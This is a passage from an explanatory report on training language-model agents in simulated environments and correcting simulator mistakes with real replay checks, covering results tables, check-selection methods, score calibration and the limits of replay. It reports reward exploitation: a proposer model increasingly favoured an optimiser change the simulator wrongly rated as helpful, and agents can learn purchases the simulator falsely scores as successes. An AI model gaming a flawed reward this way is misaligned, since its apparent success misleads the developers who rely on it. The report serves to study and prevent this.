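| Real execution only | 2,400 | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 56.5% |
| A random half real throughout | 1,200 | 61.0% |
| 75 real updates, then simulator only | 1,200 | 58.5% |
| 75 simulated updates, then real only | 1,200 | 62.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a falling real share | 1,440 | 64.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a rising real share | 1,440 | 67.0% |
| 30 real updates, then a random half real | 1,440 | 68.5% |

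The three mixtures that began with 30 real updates scored highest, and they used 40% fewer real groups than training on real execution alone. But the best of them beat real execution by only ten tasks out of 200, and it had scored 52.5% at update 120. Real execution alone had reached 66.0% by update 90, after the same number of real groups (1,440), so by that comparison the 960 simulated groups added at most 2.5 points.

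The results are stronger evidence that simulated practice can replace some real practice than that mixing the two is better. Training in a simulator can sometimes work better than training in the real environment, as in the office tasks described earlier. Li and colleagues suggest in their survey that the simulated replies in those tasks were more consistent and easier to explore than replies from a noisy real environment.

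### Correcting only the reward

Real rollouts change both the pages the agent reads and the rewards it receives. To separate these effects, Mao and colleagues tested a "history treatment", in which the shop program executes each action alongside the simulator. The simulator then writes the next page based on the real pages so far instead of its own earlier ones. The agent still sees only simulated pages.

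In one experiment, an agent that had trained this way for 150 updates continued for another 30, with the pages still simulated. It reached 60.0% with real rewards and 51.0% with simulated ones, so the source of the rewards made a difference.

A second set of experiments started from an agent trained for 75 updates in the simulator and continued its training to update 150, with a random half of the groups treated differently.

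| Treatment of the random half | Success |
|---|---|
| None (simulator only) | 56.5% |
| History treatment | 45.0% |
| Real rewards | 54.0% |
| History treatment and real rewards | 55.0% |
| History treatment, only false successes corrected | 60.5% |
| History treatment, only false failures corrected | 52.5% |
| Whole rollouts in the shop program | 63.5% |

Correcting only false successes worked better than correcting both kinds of error. This is odd, because correcting both gives the agent exactly the real reward, and it is hard to see why rewarding purchases that really were correct would do harm. Mao and colleagues don't explain the result.

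The gap is most likely due to chance, since it is only 11 tasks and each figure comes from one training run. In similar runs from the same starting point, agents with random replay checks on 12.5%, 25% and 50% of groups scored 62.0%, 53.5% and 58.5% at update 120. More checking did not reliably help, and single runs can differ by several points for no clear reason. The result is therefore weak evidence for leaving false failures uncorrected, especially in environments like the household game, where false failures are the more common error.

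The same caution applies to the advantage of fully real rollouts over simulated rollouts with real rewards, although that gap is larger and has a plausible cause. An agent that practises on invented pages learns to respond to pages the shop never shows, whatever reward it gets.

### Choosing which groups to check

If real execution is scarce, the developer has to choose the rollouts to replay without knowing which are wrong. Checking those most likely to be mislabelled seems natural. Mao and colleagues instead check the groups whose advantages they expect to change most, a method they call advantage-change querying. At each update it works as follows:

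1. A small classifier reads each simulated rollout and estimates the probability that the same actions would succeed in the shop program. It relies on the frequencies of words and word pairs.
2. For each group, a program draws 128 possible sets of real labels. Each attempt counts as a success with its estimated probability, independently of the others.
3. The program computes the advantages for each set and compares them with those from the simulated labels.
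4. It ranks the 16 groups by the average change and replays the top four. Their real results replace the simulated rewards, and the other 12 groups keep theirs.

For a group of *K* attempts and *M* draws, the score is

*q* = (1/*MK*) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> | *A*<sub>i</sub>(drawn labels *m*) − *A*<sub>i</sub>(simulated labels) |

For example, we can apply the simple advantage formula from earlier to a group of four attempts. The classifier labels three with certainty but gives the second only a 40% chance of real success.

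| Attempt | Simulated label | Chance of real success | Advantage now | Advantage if attempt 2 really failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 100% | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Success | 40% | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Failure | 0% | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Failure | 0% | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If attempt 2 really failed, the advantages change by 0.79 on average. Otherwise, they don't change. The classifier's estimated probability of failure is 60%, so the score is 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.47.

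In another group, the simulator marks all four attempts as successes, but the classifier gives each a 5% chance of having succeeded. The expected error rate is 95%, compared with 15% in the first group, so a rule based on errors would check this group first. But all four attempts probably failed, and if they did, the advantages are zero before and after the check. The check changes the advantages only if some but not all of the attempts succeeded, so this group's score is 0.16. That is lower than the first group's score, so advantage-change querying checks the first group.

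Much of the gain from this ranking comes from the pattern of simulated rewards. On 171 groups from earlier training runs, random checks changed the advantages by 0.235 on average. Ranking by expected change raised this to 0.420 even when every rollout had the same estimated probability, and to 0.471 with the classifier's estimates. The estimates mattered more in training. From the same starting point, the agent reached 61.0% with them and 55.5% with the constant probability, perhaps because a constant doesn't distinguish false successes from real ones.

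### Gains over random checks

Mao and colleagues tested the method by taking the agent that had trained for 75 updates in the simulator and continuing its training to update 120. Each cell lists success on the 200 test tasks first, then on 500 development tasks.

| Share of groups checked | Random checks | Most likely errors | Largest expected advantage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 62.0% / 62.4% | 59.5% / 58.8% | 59.5% / 59.6% |
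| 25% | 53.5% / 55.0% | 59.5% / 58.2% | 61.0% / 62.0% |
| 50% | 58.5% / 59.4% | 62.5% / 62.8% | 60.5% / 62.6% |

Their main result, a gain of 7.5 points over random checks, comes from the middle row. But with half as many checks, the random method did slightly better than any method in that row. The random run at 25% was probably unlucky, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

A comparison from the start of training is more reliable because it has three runs per method. Advantage-change querying averaged 63.7% on the test tasks, against 61.2% for random checks and 60.7% for checking likely errors. On the development tasks, the averages were 64.9%, 61.9% and 60.0%. Advantage-change querying led in all three runs, and its gain over random checks seems to be about two or three points.

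Mao and colleagues had also set aside 500 tasks for one preplanned comparison. The agent with advantage-change querying succeeded on 332 and the agent with random checks on 322. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points, so the result is inconclusive. The agent with advantage-change querying had a net lead of 14 successes on the tasks for one product, and without those tasks the agent with random checks would have been four ahead.

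Each method replayed about 36,000 actions in a run from the start, but the 13,248 labelled rollouts used to train the classifier required up to 99,197 more. A developer can reuse the classifier across runs or train it on fewer rollouts. When the classifier was trained on 1,024 labelled rollouts, which required at most 7,686 actions, the agent scored 64.5% and 67.2% in the one run tested.

### Calibrating the simulated scores

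A replay check can also help correct the rewards of rollouts that aren't replayed. Yang and colleagues do this in world-model reinforcement learning (WMRL), which they use to train machine-learning research agents. They run about 10% of the rollout groups for real and give each rollout in those groups both a simulated and a real score.

From these pairs they fit a curve that converts simulated scores into real ones and never slopes downwards. If attempts with a simulated score of 0.8 really score 0.2 on average, the curve turns 0.8 into roughly 0.2 for the unchecked groups too. They refit it as new pairs arrive. They also give each checked group more weight in the update than an unchecked one, by a factor of

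ρ = 1 + η² / η<sub>cal</sub>²

where η² is the current mean squared error of the converted scores and η<sub>cal</sub>² is the same error at the end of a warm-up period.

The table gives the computing time and the average percentile on competition leaderboards for agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. MLE-Dojo and DSBench are sets of data-science competitions.

| Training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
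|---|---|---|---|
| Real execution only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
| Simulator only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
| Simulator and real checks, no correction | – | 13.5 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 29.5 |
| WMRL | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

WMRL used less than a third of the computing time of real execution for the larger agent, and slightly under a third for the smaller one. Adding real checks without the two corrections helped much less. WMRL's lead over real execution is harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues' theory predicts only that the two methods approach the same optimum.

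Yang and colleagues expect the method to fall back on real execution when the simulator is bad, but the formula does this only weakly. If the error stays at its warm-up level, however large, ρ is 2 and the checked tenth of the groups carries about 18% of the total weight. The squared error would have to grow eightyfold for the checked groups to carry 90%.

A limit that matters more for exploitation is that the curve's only input is the simulated score, so it lowers a false success and a real one equally if both score 1. If the simulator scores a false success above a real one, the curve can at best make them equal, because it never reverses the order of two scores. The agent can learn to prefer the real success only from the checked groups.

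### A correction that keeps the order and reverses an advantage

Although the curve preserves the order of the scores, it changes the gaps between them, and this can turn encouragement into discouragement. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts:

| Simulated score | Difference from the mean of 0.6 | Corrected score | Difference from the mean of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
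| 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |

The middle attempt stays in the middle but drops below the mean, so its advantage becomes negative.

In one group from the shop, five attempts had a simulated score of 1 and another had 0.833. The curve lowered the scores of 1 to 0.756 and the 0.833 to 0.048, and the lower-scoring attempt's advantage fell from +0.20 to −1.07. This was probably an improvement, because only a full score counts as success in these experiments. But such changes make it harder to choose which groups to check, because advantage-change querying estimates changes in advantage before the curve is applied. In one run, the curve altered the advantages in 77 of 240 unchecked groups.

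WMRL helped less in the shop than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With random checks from the start of training, the agent scored 55.0% on the test tasks when it learned from raw simulated scores and 61.0% with WMRL. Simply counting each simulated purchase as a success or a failure gave 61.5%.

### Using the checks to improve the simulator

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, feed real results back to the simulator. They train a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The simulator is a second language model, which predicts how much each proposal would help based on records of 100 real experiments. At three points in training, they run the current proposals with the highest predictions and add the results to the records. These runs took another 100 experiments, while the simulator scored about 25,000 proposals.

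They also describe a clear case of exploitation. The simulator predicted that a change to the optimiser would improve NanoChat, a small open-source language model, by 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalised scale, but it actually made the model worse by 1.46. When the simulator's records stayed fixed, the change's share of NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. After the first round of checks added the change's real results to the records, its share fell to 8%.

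With fixed records, the simulator also eventually tended to favor worse proposals over better ones. The similarity between simulated and real advantages, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. With regular checks, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.71.

Checking the highest-rated proposals worked better than checking random ones. On new tasks with conventional language models, the resulting proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.01706 bits per byte, compared with 0.01084 for random checks. In the shop, the highest-rated groups would often be those in which every attempt succeeded, and correcting them might not change any advantages. Lin and colleagues' checks are useful even then, because each result affects later predictions.

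### Keeping the simulation short

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), limiting the length of simulated rollouts is the most common defence against compounding errors. *DynaWeb* (2026) applies it to agents that use websites. Each simulated rollout starts from a page recorded in a real session, often partway through a task, and lasts at most five steps. A language model then judges whether the agent completed the task. Half of the training rollouts are real expert sessions.

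The agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It did best when simulations averaged four to five steps. Shorter ones often ended before the agent could finish anything, and longer ones accumulated invented content. Adding real expert sessions improved results until their share reached about 40%, after which there was little further gain.

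However, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies, got better results from longer simulations over the range of lengths tested. The paper suggests that longer simulations reached the goal more often, which gave the agent more successes to learn from. The best length probably depends on how fast errors build up and how far the agent starts from a reward.

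A short simulation also can't prevent one-step errors, such as confirming an invented booking code. Starting from a real list of bookings makes that error less likely, but the judge at the end may still accept a confirmation that contradicts the list.

Gou and colleagues' method can work without simulated replies by using decisions that the model makes with notes from earlier attempts. Learning to imitate those decisions raised success from 5.3% to 51.4% on 749 software tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 tasks that the notes did not cover.

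### When replay is impossible or misleading

Replaying eight attempts in a live shop could result in eight purchases. To avoid this, a developer can use a test account or a copy of the service, if there is one, or stop the replay before the last step and check only that step's arguments.

Li and colleagues, who built the shop simulator, use simulation to protect against irreversible steps. Before buying, their agent rehearses the purchase in the simulator and goes ahead only if the simulator predicts success. With up to ten rehearsals, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Rehearsal would help less if the agent had learned to make purchases that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed.

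Services also change, so a correct attempt can fail on replay, for example if Thursday's flight has sold out since the simulation. *DynaWeb* dropped some test tasks because live websites had become inaccessible, and ran its tests at about the same time of day to keep conditions similar. One safeguard is to include a known working rollout in the replays. If it fails too, the service has probably changed.

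The hardest problem is that the agent chose its actions in response to simulated replies. Suppose a customer includes her booking code in her request. In one attempt, the agent uses that code directly. In a more careful attempt, it first searches for her bookings, and the simulator, which has no records, makes up a different code. The agent copies the made-up code into its next call, as it should with a real tool. On replay, the first attempt succeeds and the careful one fails, so the corrected rewards teach the agent not to look things up.

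A replay therefore shows whether a fixed list of actions works, but the policy can get a different result when it acts for itself. An agent that saw the real page might have noticed a missing option and chosen another product. This may help explain why replays in the shop succeeded less often than direct attempts there.

Developers can reduce this problem by checking the first call that fails on replay. If that call contains a code or product name that came only from the simulator, the failure is weak evidence about the agent. Rerunning the task entirely in the real tool would be fairer than recording a failure.
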